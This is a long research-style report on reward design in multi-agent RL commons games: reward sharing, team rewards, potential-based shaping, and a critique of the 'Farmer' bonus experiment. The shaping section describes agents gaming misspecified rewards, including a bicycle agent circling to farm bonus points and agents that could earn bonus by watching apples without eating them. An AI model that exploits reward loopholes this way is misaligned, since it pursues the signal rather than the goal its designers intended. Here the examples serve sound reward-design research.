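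Sharing can help a great deal even when the level is infinite and there is no threshold at which the problem disappears. Suppose seven users each choose an amount x and each earn x times (1 − the total taken). The group does best when the total taken is 0.5. With s = 1, the users settle on a total of 0.875 and earn 44% of the best possible earnings. With s = 0.25, they settle on a total of 0.64 and earn 93%.

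Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest s at which every agent still does better by cooperating. It lies between 1/n and 1, and a high level means that a little sharing is enough. Nobody can calculate it for a game as complicated as Commons Harvest, so Willis and colleagues trained agents at a series of values of s and looked for the largest one at which the group's harvest was still close to its highest.

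They first trained PPO agents on an individual reward, in five runs. Each run started with a single agent and added others one at a time up to seven, with 9,000 episodes of training at each stage. The lone agent collected the most apples. Groups of two, three and four kept the orchard in good condition in all five runs. With five, six and seven agents, the harvest collapsed because the agents quickly ate everything and nothing could regrow.

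The researchers then took the seven agents that had learned to strip the orchard and lowered s in steps, continuing the training at each step. They deliberately chose this hard starting point because if agents move from a selfish equilibrium to a cooperative one, the cooperation is less likely to be an accident of where they started. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training for values of s near the threshold, averaged over the five runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The second column compares the weight on an agent's own apple with the weight on another agent's.

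| s | Own apple : another's apple | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 5 : 1 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 3 : 1 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.29 | 5 : 2 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.25 | 2 : 1 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.22 | 5 : 3 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.18 | 4 : 3 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In the orchard, the total nearly doubled between s = 0.33 and s = 0.29, and sharing more after that brought no further gain. Willis and colleagues therefore put the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. At s = 0.46 the standard deviation was larger than the average, which suggests that some runs had recovered while others had not. By s = 0.29 all five runs had recovered.

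For Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, they estimate a level between 0.25 and 0.29. That figure is less secure. The total at s = 0.29 counts as worse than the best only because the researchers used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, and its p-value was 0.06. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the estimate would have moved up a step. Recordings from one run show how behaviour changed. Before any sharing, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and dropped the job as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them had become a full-time cleaner. It ate no apples and lived off its share of everyone else's. (Sharing did not raise the total in the third game they tried, Externality Mushrooms, which turned out not to be a social dilemma by their definition.)

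Because the researchers lowered s step by step, the agents at s = 0.29 had also trained for longer than the agents at s = 0.46. Either the sharing or the extra training could therefore have ended the collapse, but a second set of runs largely settles which. Willis and colleagues put together seven policies that had each learned the orchard alone, and held s fixed. The agents reached a cooperative equilibrium both when s was at the estimated level and when they shared a team reward, but not when s = 1.

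### Why one value of C does not fit

The apple sum predicts the direction of these results but not the numbers. If restraint returns among seven agents at an s of about 0.3, C must be about 2. But with C = 2 and an individual reward, agents already gain from over-harvesting in a group of three, and groups of three and four did well. For the collapse to start with the fifth agent, C must be between 4 and 5. Seven agents should then have recovered once s fell to a value between 0.57 and 0.71, but they didn't.

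The most likely reason is that the agents were behaving in opposite ways at the start of the two halves of the experiment. As the groups grew, each new stage started with agents that had been looking after the trees, so an apple left on a branch would probably still be there later. When the researchers began to lower s, the seven agents were stripping every patch, so if one agent left an apple, a neighbour would usually take it.

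A small extension of the calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose C stays at 4.5 and a neighbour eats two out of every three apples that an agent leaves. At s = 0.29, taking an apple changes the agent's reward by 0.29 − 0.64 = −0.35. Leaving it also changes the reward by an average of −0.35, because two times in three the neighbour eats it, which does the same damage to the orchard and gives the agent only about 0.12. The agent is therefore indifferent at almost exactly the weight where the real groups recovered. The two-thirds figure is an assumption chosen to produce this match, so the calculation shows only that one value of C could be compatible with both results.

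The runs with a fixed s offer some independent support. They included a weight slightly above the range Willis and colleagues had estimated. Agents that came straight from the single-player orchard also learned to cooperate at that weight, though more slowly. A group seems to need more sharing to recover from a ruined orchard than to avoid ruining one. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend the lower value to anyone who can't be sure where the agents will start.

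Other differences probably contribute. C is a single number, although its true value varies from apple to apple. Besides diluting each agent's share of the loss, a larger group means more harvesting and more random exploratory moves, and makes coordination harder. So the self-interest level of 0.3 is specific to a particular map, group size and training procedure, and is not a constant for all shared orchards.

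### What a team reward costs

Under Apt and Schäfer's measure, if some amount of concern for the group makes the best outcome an equilibrium, any larger amount does too. A designer could therefore use a team reward, which works fairly well in the orchard. In *SocialJax*, agents with a team reward earned about six times as much as selfish ones. But a team reward also makes learning harder, so agents may not learn to reach the equilibrium even when it exists.

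A shared reward makes credit assignment difficult because an agent can't easily tell whether its own actions raised the reward. Suppose seven agents each have a one-in-ten chance of eating an apple at any step. Over ten steps, the number of apples the other six eat has a standard deviation of about 2.3. Under a team reward, an agent has to detect the effect of one apple of its own amid that variation. At s = 0.29, its own apple counts as much as 2.5 of theirs, so its effect is 2.5 times as large relative to the variation. An individual reward doesn't count the other agents' apples at all.

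Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe these misleading signals and a related failure, the "lazy agent" problem. They illustrate it with a two-player football team whose only reward is the number of goals. Once one player becomes the better scorer, a shot by the weaker player usually loses the team a chance to score, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs. In their experiments, when one learner controlled both agents, one agent was active and the other idle. Separate learners were misled mainly by rewards for things a teammate did out of sight. Their remedy keeps the team reward but trains the agents' value estimates to add up to the team's value, so that each agent's contribution is learned during training.

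*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) likewise reports that agents become complacent because they cannot work out their own contribution to a joint reward, and adds that seeing only part of the environment makes this worse. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports the same problem in groups of language models trained together.

The clearest measurement of the loss in reward comes from Clean Up. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six PPO agents whose rewards combined an agent's own reward, the average for its two-member team and the average for the whole group. Agents with a purely individual reward did worst. Agents rewarded only with the group average earned 230.3 each per episode. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward and 0.8 on the group average, agents earned 305.5, about a third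 more. This change raised s in the exchange formula from 0.17 to 0.33.

The extra reward came from a better division of labour. With the full team reward, the most common outcome was four agents cleaning the river and two picking apples. Each cleaner received so much reward from the two pickers' apples that it had little reason to try picking, although the group would have gained if it had. Giving each agent a small individual stake in the apples it picked led two of the four cleaners to switch to picking. Lazy agents get stuck for a similar reason, though these cleaners were working.

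Agents could also do well when sharing reward with only one partner. They earned 299.4 each with weights of 0.2 on their own reward, 0.8 on their pair's, and 0 on the wider group's. In two of the three pairs, one agent learned to go to the river and the other to the trees. When the pair's weight dropped to 0.6, only one pair divided the work fully, and earnings fell to 249.8. The choice of partners may therefore matter as much as the amount of reward shared.

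The evidence that a team reward hurts performance is weaker for the orchard. Willis and colleagues got their best results at the self-interest level, not with the team reward, in both the orchard and Clean Up, and they suggest that the larger individual stake eases the credit problem. But the orchard totals at s = 0.29, 0.25 and 0.22 are too close to distinguish statistically. Idle agents are also not always a failure in a game where the task is to take less. Even at their best, seven agents together collected less than one agent alone, so with a team reward everyone would have gained if one of them had harvested and the other six had stood in an empty corner.

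Engineers have also changed the weight during training. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, had a setting called "team spirit". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula, with τ for team spirit and ρᵢ for the reward that each of the five players earns itself:

rᵢ = (1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ · (average of the five players' ρ)

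OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training, which lowers s from 0.76 to 0.2. The goal was always for the whole team to win, but a low τ gave each player a clearer signal while it was learning to fight and move. In a comparison of early training, agents learned fastest with τ = 0 at the very beginning, but intermediate values soon overtook it. OpenAI expected τ = 1 to be best later on, but the comparison did not run that far. OpenAI also subtracted the opposing team's average reward, which is a relative reward with λ = 1. This suits Dota 2, where one team must lose and the two teams have no common harvest to protect.

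### Who ends up with the apples

Reward exchange equalises the rewards that agents learn from, but some agents may still harvest more apples than others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) trained seven PPO agents in the orchard. In some groups, each agent's reward was its own plus a multiple of the other agents' average recent reward. These groups had the highest total harvest in the experiment, but almost all of the extra apples went to one agent.

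The researchers also calculated Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' returns that drops towards zero if any agent earns nothing. The most productive groups scored lower on this measure than agents trained on the plain individual reward. Mohamed and colleagues advise caution here, since a control that ignored the other agents scored highest in the orchard. The split was starker in Clean Up, where a group of five whose rewards counted one another produced 1,530 apples, about 300 per agent. Its poorest member earned nothing throughout training, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning.

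These figures look very different from the near-perfect equality that Radke and colleagues report for widely shared rewards, mainly because they measure equality after sharing, when a team reward is equal by definition, while Mohamed and colleagues measure what each agent earned in the game. The right measure depends on whether the agents actually transfer anything to each other. Willis and colleagues have a real transfer in mind, and give the example of fishing nations that exchange part of their profits. A country that kept its boats in port would still be paid. If the exchange exists only inside the training program, the agent that cleans the river gets nothing it could spend.

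The exchange formula also requires every agent's reward to be visible during training, which is easy in a simulation but often impossible outside one. Mohamed and colleagues tried to remove this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then apply the same prediction to what it observes the others seeing and doing. In the orchard, agents using the best version of this method harvested twice as many apples in total as agents trained on the plain reward, and on average ate them four times later in the episode. They still did worse than groups whose agents could see one another's true rewards. Part of the reason was the beam's 50-point penalty, which overwhelmed the one-point apple rewards that the agents were trying to learn to predict.

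## A bonus meant to protect apples: the "Farmer" experiment

Reward sharing changes whose apples count in an agent's reward. A designer can instead leave each agent with the reward for its own apples and add a bonus for something else, such as keeping a tree alive. This is called reward shaping, and the agent then learns from

r′ = r + b·f

Here r is the ordinary reward, f measures whatever the designer wants to encourage, and b sets the size of the bonus.

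In 2024, seven participants in an AI safety course gave some agents in the orchard a bonus for having apples in view. They named these agents Farmers and hoped they would let the trees recover. In their tests, the Farmers had the largest share of depleted orchards. The participants called the result inconclusive, but the project's public summary mentions misaligned incentives and selfish behaviour, which could lead a reader to conclude that the bonus made the agents selfish.

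### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

A badly chosen bonus can give an agent a reason to abandon its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, illustrates the problem with a bicycle on a short row of squares leading to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, the bicycle gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back. It can then go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time, without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point.

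The solution is to make the agent pay the bonus back when it undoes its progress. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and the bonus for going from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. If the bicycle's squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1, a move forward still earns 3 extra points but a move back costs 3 extra. Going forward and back again now costs 2 points in total, exactly as it did before the designer added a bonus.

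The same cancelling happens over a whole episode. The first bonus contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, which the agent discounts by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). Adding up all the bonuses leaves

F(s₀, s₁) + γ·F(s₁, s₂) + γ²·F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

This total depends on where the agent starts and on nothing it does afterwards. The bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. (An episode that stops after T steps leaves a remainder of γᵀ times the last potential. With γ = 0.99, that factor is only about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps.)

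When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so researchers look for a Nash equilibrium instead of a single best policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based bonuses leave these equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive one. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the bonus again shifts all of an agent's possible returns by the same amount, so its best reply stays the same. Devlin and Kudenko argue that this also applies to agents that see only part of their environment, as in the orchard, if the potential depends on what the agent observes.

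Bonuses of any other form lack this guarantee. Ng and colleagues showed that such bonuses may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the result to Nash equilibria. These proofs show that such a bonus can change the equilibria in some game, but not necessarily in the orchard.

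Researchers still build on potential-based shaping. *MARS-RA* (2026) uses potentials to reward agents for their estimated contributions without biasing the objective, and *ARMS* (2026) compares its automatic shaping method with potential-based shaping.

The guarantee also means that if stripping the trees is an equilibrium under the plain reward, it is still an equilibrium with a potential-based bonus. But when a game has several equilibria, the bonus can affect which one the agents learn, because it changes what they try early in training. Devlin and Kudenko show that, for agents that keep a table with one estimate per state and action, adding the bonus is equivalent to raising each initial estimate by Φ(s).

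They tested this in a small game with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe route worth 9 points and a risky one, on which each agent then picks one of two actions. A match earns 10 points and a mismatch loses 10. Without a bonus, the agents settled on the best outcome 72% of the time. Potential-based bonuses that favoured matching raised this to 100%. Those that favoured mismatching lowered it to 0%, but the agents then took the safe route, because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. The researchers also tried a bonus that was not potential-based and gave 30 points for a mismatch, among other rewards. With this bonus, a mismatch was worth 20 points, and the agents learned to mismatch.

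The orchard may have several equilibria too. In the *SocialJax* experiments, an agent did better by holding back when all the others held back. A potential-based bonus might therefore help a group learn restraint even though it doesn't change any agent's incentives.

### Paying agents to look at apples

The Farmer bonus instead gives the agent b at each step while an apple is in view, and never deducts anything later.

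To see the difference, imagine a designer trying to produce the same payments from a potential, with γ = 0.99. An agent that stands still with an apple in view must receive γΦ − Φ = b at each step, which gives Φ = −100b. Let Φ be 0 when no apple is in view. The formula then fixes the other payments as well:

| What happens during the step | Potential-based bonus | Farmer bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The apple stays in view | +b | +b |
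| An apple comes into view | −99b | 0 |
| The agent eats the only apple in view | +100b | 0 |
| No apple is in view before or after | 0 | 0 |

Receiving b at every step from now on is worth b/(1 − 0.99) = 100b, so the 100b for eating the apple exactly replaces the rewards that the agent gives up. The potential-based bonus therefore leaves the agent's incentive to eat the apple unchanged.

The Farmer bonus offers no such compensation. An agent that eats the apple loses all the later reward for looking at it, which gives it a new reason to leave the apple on the tree. But the bonus adds a reward for a well-stocked orchard, which is only a means to a large harvest, and if b is large enough, the agent earns the most reward by standing next to a full tree and never eating.

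*MARS-RA* cites earlier work in which researchers expressed arbitrary bonuses as potentials that change over time. If the Farmer bonus were expressed this way, it could still guide learning but would no longer change what an agent gains by eating the last apple.

### The course project

In *Melting Pot Cohort 68*, Parreño, Francis and colleagues (2024) describe the Farmer experiment as one of several on Melting Pot's open orchard. They had four weeks for the project, which was part of a course run by BlueDot Impact, and BlueDot named it one of the top submissions. In their short summary, *Exploring MARL Safety in meltingpot*, they write that the reward experiment "examines the potential for misaligned incentives leading to selfish behavior".

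That phrase describes the experiment's topic, not its result, and it doesn't fit the bonus well. Parreño and colleagues explain in the full report that they intended the bonus to encourage agents to conserve apples and let them regrow. None of their agents received a reward designed to make them more selfish.

They trained five populations of agents:

| Population | Training conditions |
|---|---|
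| Open (the baseline) | The usual rules |
| Farmer | A bonus for apples in view |
| No-zap | No beam |
| Scarcity | Apples regrow at half the usual rate |
| Private property | Walls, and apple fields in different places |

The agents were independent learners. Parreño and colleagues then tested the populations alone and in combination, such as five Farmers with two private-property agents. They also varied the regrowth rate and how often agents could fire the beam, running 15 episodes per setting. In the regrowth tests, they counted an orchard as fully depleted if the agents' reward did not increase for 50 steps.

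The report describes the Farmer bonus in three ways. In one place it is a reward for ensuring that apples regrow, which encourages agents to leave the last apple. Elsewhere it is a reward for observing the apple field next to the agent, or for having apples anywhere in view. These rewards would have different effects. For example, an agent can strip one patch and still collect a bonus for apples in view, as long as it can see another patch with apples.

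The report also omits the size of the bonus, so readers can't judge from the report alone whether it was large enough to matter. The project's code is public, in a repository on the GitHub account whymath that builds on the code for a 2023 Melting Pot contest.

### Good returns and bare orchards

Parreño and colleagues report that in the default setting, with no other population present, the Farmers had the highest average reward and less inequality than other agents. Yet they also had the highest share of depleted orchards overall, above 40% in every environment. The share for the no-zap agents was between 10% and 20% at the normal regrowth rate, and the baseline agents' share was slightly lower.

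Parreño and colleagues found no substantial difference between the Farmers and the other agents overall. They judged the experiment "fairly inconclusive", blamed the small bonus, and proposed making it 10 or 100 times larger.

Several statements in the report are hard to reconcile:

| Subject | One statement | Another statement |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' returns | The highest average reward in the default setting | Slightly behind the baseline's average of about 50 |
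| Farmers and other agents | The highest share of depleted orchards | No substantial difference |
| Depletion in training conditions | No-zap agents never depleted the default orchard in 10 episodes | Most tests ended in depletion, even in the agents' training environment |
| Collusion | Independent learning without communication rules it out | Rising inequality may indicate it |

Some of these conflicts may come from loose wording. The Farmers could have led in the default setting and trailed on average elsewhere, and "no substantial difference" may refer only to rewards, which were similar across all populations. The statements about depletion in training conditions are harder to reconcile, because the no-zap agents were among the best and may not be typical of the rest. Quoting only the 40% figure, or only the high default reward, is misleading.

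The results from mixed groups were inconclusive. When Farmers made up the main group and baseline agents were the visitors, the Farmers generally earned more. When the roles were reversed, the results did not consistently mirror this pattern, and Parreño and colleagues concluded that they needed more episodes.

### The regrowth and beam tests

The regrowth tests multiplied the normal chances of regrowth by nine factors between 0.01 and 100. With any reduction, the baseline agents had stripped the orchard almost completely after 200 steps. The mildest reduction cut regrowth to about a third. An empty spot that would normally refill in 40 steps then takes about 126, so an agent that returns to each patch at its usual pace will take too much. Parreño and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned habits that happened to protect the last apple at the normal regrowth rate, rather than learning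 to protect it.

The scarcity agents did worse than the baseline and emptied even the default orchard after about 1,000 steps. Parreño and colleagues had expected training with slow regrowth to make these agents hardier. The researchers suspect that all their agents were poorly trained. If so, these comparisons are mostly between agents that harvest badly in different ways.

The beam tests used cooldowns (the number of steps an agent must wait between shots) from 1 to 2,000. *Commons Harvest*, meltingpot-pz's documentation for a version of the game in another software framework, lists a standard cooldown of 2 steps and a removal time of only 4 steps after a hit, compared with 25 in the 2017 game. The beam therefore prevents much less harvesting. With a 4-step removal and a cooldown of 10, even an agent that never missed could keep a single rival out only 40% of the time.

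The cooldown made little difference to returns in the first 1,000 steps. Inequality stayed low until about step 1,500 and then grew, especially among the scarcity agents. The Farmers had their highest share of depleted orchards at a cooldown of 1, although their rewards remained fairly equal. Parreño and colleagues suggest that constant firing could have made the Farmers more aggressive and led them to collude in eating everything.

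There is a simpler explanation. Agents don't learn during Melting Pot tests, so the Farmers could not have developed a more aggressive policy in response to the new cooldown. If all the agents eat quickly, they will empty an orchard in roughly equal shares without coordinating. Inequality can also rise late in an episode without collusion if a few agents happen to be near the last living patch.

At a cooldown of 2, the no-zap agents depleted fewer orchards than the baseline agents, but the baseline agents did better at the other settings. This reversal suggests that the tests were noisy. The no-zap agents had trained without the beam. If they couldn't fire it in these tests either, the cooldown didn't affect them, and any variation in their results between cooldowns was chance.

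### How large the bonus would need to be

A simple calculation shows what size of bonus could work. At each step, an agent beside an apple can eat it for 1 point or leave it and receive the bonus b. An eaten apple grows back with probability p per step, and a rival takes a spared apple with probability q per step. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

Compare eating now with waiting one step and then eating. By waiting, the agent gives up 1 point now and receives b. Waiting also makes it more likely that the agent will have an apple to eat at the next step. If it waits, the apple is there with chance (1 − q) + q·p, since a rival may take it and it may grow back. If it eats now, an apple is there with chance p. The difference between these chances is (1 − q)(1 − p), and an apple at the next step is worth γ now. The agent therefore does better by waiting if

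b > 1 − γ(1 − q)(1 − p)

The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so if waiting is better once, it is always better, and the agent never eats the apple.

With no rivals, the agent spares the last apple in a patch, which will not grow back (p = 0), if b is above 1 − 0.99 = 0.010. A direct comparison gives the same threshold, since receiving b at every step is worth 100b and eating the apple is worth 1. For an apple that grows back with a chance of 0.01 per step, the threshold is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. So if b is between 0.010 and about 0.020, the agent leaves the last apple and eats the one that regrows. If b is higher, it eats neither.

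If rivals take a spared apple with probability 0.1 per step, the thresholds become 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109 and 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.118. The bonus has to be about ten times larger because a spared apple soon disappears, and the useful range is slightly narrower.

The chance of 0.01 is a round number for illustration. In meltingpot-pz, the chances for the open orchard are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.025 for spots with one, two, and three or more apples nearby. On the other two maps, the chance with one apple nearby is 0.001. The table gives the bonus above which the agent stops eating each kind of apple.

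| Chance of regrowth per step | Threshold without rivals | Threshold with rivals (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (last apple in a patch) | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 0.0025 (one apple nearby) | 0.012 | 0.111 |
| 0.005 (two nearby) | 0.015 | 0.113 |
| 0.01 (the example) | 0.020 | 0.118 |
| 0.025 (three or more nearby) | 0.035 | 0.131 |

A well-chosen bonus could therefore produce sensible harvesting. With no rivals and b = 0.016, the agent leaves sparse patches alone and eats apples that have at least three others nearby.

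But the right bonus depends on what the other agents do, and they are learning too. If rivals take one spared apple in ten at each step, a bonus of 0.016 is far too small, while 0.115 is enough to stop the agent from eating the last apple. If the rivals also learn to hold back, q falls towards zero and 0.115 becomes much too large. Watching an apple forever is then worth 11.5 points, while eating it whenever it grows back, when the chance of regrowth is 0.01, is worth only 1.99. The agents would leave the trees full, and the harvest would be close to zero.

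This makes a tenfold increase risky. Without rivals, it would put the bonus between 0.010 and 0.020 only if the original bonus was between 0.001 and 0.002. With rivals, the original would have to be between 0.0109 and 0.0118. Raising the bonus in smaller steps would be much more likely to reach the useful range.

The calculation assumes that the agent always stays beside the apple and eats a regrown apple before any rival can, that the chances p and q never change, and that the game never ends. It also assumes that the agent receives b separately for each visible apple. If the agent instead received a single bonus however many apples it could see, it could eat all but one without losing any of that bonus. This would remove most of the danger of the agent eating too little, but the bonus would protect only the last apple in view, which may be in a different patch from the one the agent is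 stripping.

The calculation also leaves out the new apples that a spared apple helps to grow. These can matter more than the bonus to an agent alone in the orchard, so it might need hardly any bonus. If one empty spot has a 0.01 chance of refilling at each step, it is worth 0.99 points to an agent that eats every apple there, almost as much as the last apple. The thresholds are more realistic when other agents eat most of what grows back.

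### Reading the depletion figures

A bonus that was too small would explain why the Farmers behaved much like the baseline agents, but not why they depleted more orchards.

A small bonus may make over-harvesting worse. If b is below the threshold, the agent still eats every apple it reaches, but it also earns reward for moving to places where it can see apples. This could teach it to find dense patches sooner. In the 2017 experiment, the orchard collapsed as agents became better at finding apples. This would also fit the Farmers' high reward in the default setting, but it is a guess, because Parreño and colleagues did not measure how quickly the agents found apples.

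The depletion measure may also have counted some living orchards as dead. Suppose only one patch remains, with four empty spots that each have one living apple nearby. At the open orchard's regrowth rate, there is a 61% chance that no new apple appears in 50 steps. If the agents sensibly leave the living apple alone, their reward does not increase during that time and the orchard counts as depleted. An agent that holds back is more likely to trigger this error than one that eats everything it sees. Parreño and colleagues recognise part of the problem and recommend counting depleted apple fields directly to identify agents that are not gathering. The error probably explains only some of the Farmers' depleted orchards, though, since agents that rarely ate would have had much lower returns than the baseline.

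Parreño and colleagues do not specify whether the Farmers' rewards in the tests included the bonus. If they did, the Farmers' high average reward does not necessarily mean that they ate more apples. But 50 steps without any reward would then be stronger evidence of a bare orchard, because the agents would have neither eaten apples nor had any in view.

Chance could also explain the result. If a share above 40% comes from 15 episodes, at least 7 ended in depletion. With exactly 7, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 70%. Two populations with the same true rate would show a gap at least as large as 7 versus 3 depleted orchards out of 15 about a quarter of the time. The Farmers did badly in every environment, so a few unlucky episodes are a less likely cause. But all of these tests seem to have used the same trained Farmers, and training also involves chance. In the reward-sharing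 experiments by Willis and colleagues, some runs recovered while others with the same reward apparently did not. Separating the effect of the bonus from an unlucky training run would require training several populations independently with each reward.

Even a reliable increase in depletion would not show that the bonus made the Farmers selfish, because they may have harvested badly, harming themselves as well as the others. The experiment offers weak evidence that one conservation bonus, of unreported size, did not noticeably restrain the Farmers' harvesting. It provides no evidence on whether a reward that favours selfishness makes agents selfish, because Parreño and colleagues never trained agents on one.

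## Telling selfish policies from badly trained ones

A bare orchard alone isn't enough to tell why agents stripped it. Any group that does so, including the Farmers, may have harvested badly rather than selfishly. An agent might take the last apple in a patch because it gains from doing so, because it never learned the value of leaving the apple on the tree, because it rarely tried leaving one, or because conditions have changed since training. In this report, the agent is selfish only if it gains from taking the apple and the others lose more than it gains.

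### Four causes and how to separate them

| Cause | What the data look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Taking pays | With the same partners, an agent that holds back earns less | Replace one agent's policy and compare its returns |
| The agent has not learned the delayed cost | Holding back would earn the agent more, but training does not lead there | Make the cost arrive sooner, or start from a policy that already holds back |
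| The agent has explored too little | Runs with the same reward end in different places | Change the starting policies, the amount of random exploration or the algorithm |
| The policy breaks in new conditions | The orchard is healthy in training and bare in the test | Run the same policy in both, without further learning |

These causes can occur together, so one positive test doesn't rule out the others.

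One way to check for an incentive to act selfishly is to let agents that already cooperate keep learning. Eccles and colleagues did this in Clean Up, the river-cleaning game. They first trained a self-interested agent alongside four imitators that matched how much it cleaned, and it learned to clean. They then let several copies of this agent learn together without the imitators. Cleaning and total reward soon fell. The agents already knew how to clean, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the decline.

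Researchers can test whether delay is the obstacle by changing when a reward arrives but not its size. Hughes and colleagues improved cooperation by penalizing agents for earning more or less than the others, but the benefit disappeared when the penalty came later. Whether agents learn from a harm can therefore depend on when it arrives, and the harm from over-harvesting naturally arrives late.

Another control puts one learner in charge of every agent, which removes competition between learners. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2024) tests this in a grid-world Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by catching a stag together but can settle for smaller prey alone. In the more complex maps, a single policy controlling both hunters still learned poor strategies, so rivalry between learners can't explain the result. But a joint policy has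 its own difficulties, because it must choose among combinations of actions. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 combinations, while seven have about two million, so this control suits only small groups.

A policy can also depend on the particular partners it trained with. Melting Pot includes "universalization" tests, which fill every place in a group with copies of the same agent. In a game about chemical reactions, Leibo and colleagues found agents that did well with their training partners but badly in this test, because some had learned specialised roles and relied on others to do the rest. In an orchard game, a similar failure could be mistaken for selfishness.

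### Drawing a Schelling diagram

The Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, tests directly whether taking pays. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They choose one set of policies to count as cooperating and another to count as defecting. They might, for example, train one group on a shared reward and another on individual rewards.
2. They fill a group of n agents with k cooperators and n − k defectors, switch off learning, and play many episodes. The average return of the cooperators is R_c(k), and that of the defectors is R_d(k).
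3. They repeat this for every k from 0 to n.
4. For each number x of cooperating co-players, they plot what one more agent earns by cooperating, R_c(x + 1), and by defecting, R_d(x).

The "+ 1" is there because an agent that cooperates adds itself to the cooperators. These invented returns for four agents show why it matters:

| Other agents cooperating (x) | Return from cooperating, R_c(x + 1) | Return from defecting, R_d(x) |
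|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 35 |
| 2 | 45 | 50 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 |

In a group with three cooperators and one defector, the defector earns 60 and the cooperators earn 45 each. The defector would earn 70 if it cooperated too. Defecting harms it as well as the others, so its policy is poor rather than selfish. Comparing earnings only within this group would make the defector appear to be exploiting the cooperators.

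Hughes and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma has three conditions. An agent must earn more when all cooperate than when all defect (here 70 against 20), and more when all cooperate than when it cooperates alone (70 against 10). Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. The example has fear, since an agent facing only defectors earns 20 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. It has no greed, since an agent facing only cooperators earns 60 by defecting and 70 by cooperating. The dilemma therefore has two stable outcomes, in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects. Willis and colleagues' definition also requires every additional cooperator to raise the group's total, which here climbs from 80 to 115, 150, 195 and 280 as the number of cooperators rises from zero to four.

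The averages come from a limited number of episodes, so comparing them requires statistical tests. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) applies such tests to people playing Clean Up. Cooperators averaged 372 when everyone cooperated, and defectors averaged 110 when everyone defected, a gap too large to be due to chance.

### Commons Harvest passes the test

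Willis and colleagues drew the diagram for seven agents in the open orchard, averaging over 225 episodes for each mix of cooperators and defectors. The defectors had trained on individual rewards and usually ate the last apple in a patch. The cooperators had trained with enough reward sharing to learn restraint. The orchard met all three of their conditions: each additional cooperator raised the total harvest, everyone did better when all cooperated than when all defected, and an agent earned more by defecting, whatever the others did.

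When Guo and colleagues drew the diagram for the *SocialJax* version, they found fear but no greed. Both diagrams show that the orchard is a dilemma, but whether greed is present seems to depend on the policies and the version of the game that researchers use.

Separately trained cooperators and defectors may also differ in skill. The *OpenSocialJax* experiments largely avoid this problem by using one language model, GPT-6-Luna, for all five players. Guo and colleagues changed only a short passage in its instructions, telling it to care either about the whole group or only about its own score. In their orchard game, OpenHarvest, defecting earned a higher score than cooperating at every mix of cooperators and defectors. This is good evidence of an incentive to defect, although each mix had only three episodes of five trials.

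A Schelling diagram compares only two kinds of policy, and a third might beat both, such as holding back until a rival approaches. It also describes only one moment in training. When Perolat and colleagues compared agents that fired the beam with agents that didn't, the diagram changed as the agents learned. After 500 episodes, replacing a firing agent with a peaceful one lowered everyone else's return. After 3,000 episodes, when more than five agents were peaceful, the same replacement helped the agents that still fired and hurt the peaceful ones.

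### The mushrooms that looked selfish

In Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot game, behaviour that looks selfish can be a failure to learn. Five agents eat mushrooms of several colours. A red one gives the eater 1 point. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, or 0.4 each. A blue one gives 3 points split among the other four. Agapiou and colleagues classed the game as a social dilemma in which an action affects everyone immediately.

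PPO agents trained from scratch in a group of five, each on its own reward, ate almost nothing but red mushrooms. Willis and colleagues drew the Schelling diagram and found that agents generally earned more with policies that ate more of the shared mushrooms, so the red diet is weak evidence that individual rewards had made the agents selfish. The group's total was also highest with one defector, so the game failed their first condition for a social dilemma.

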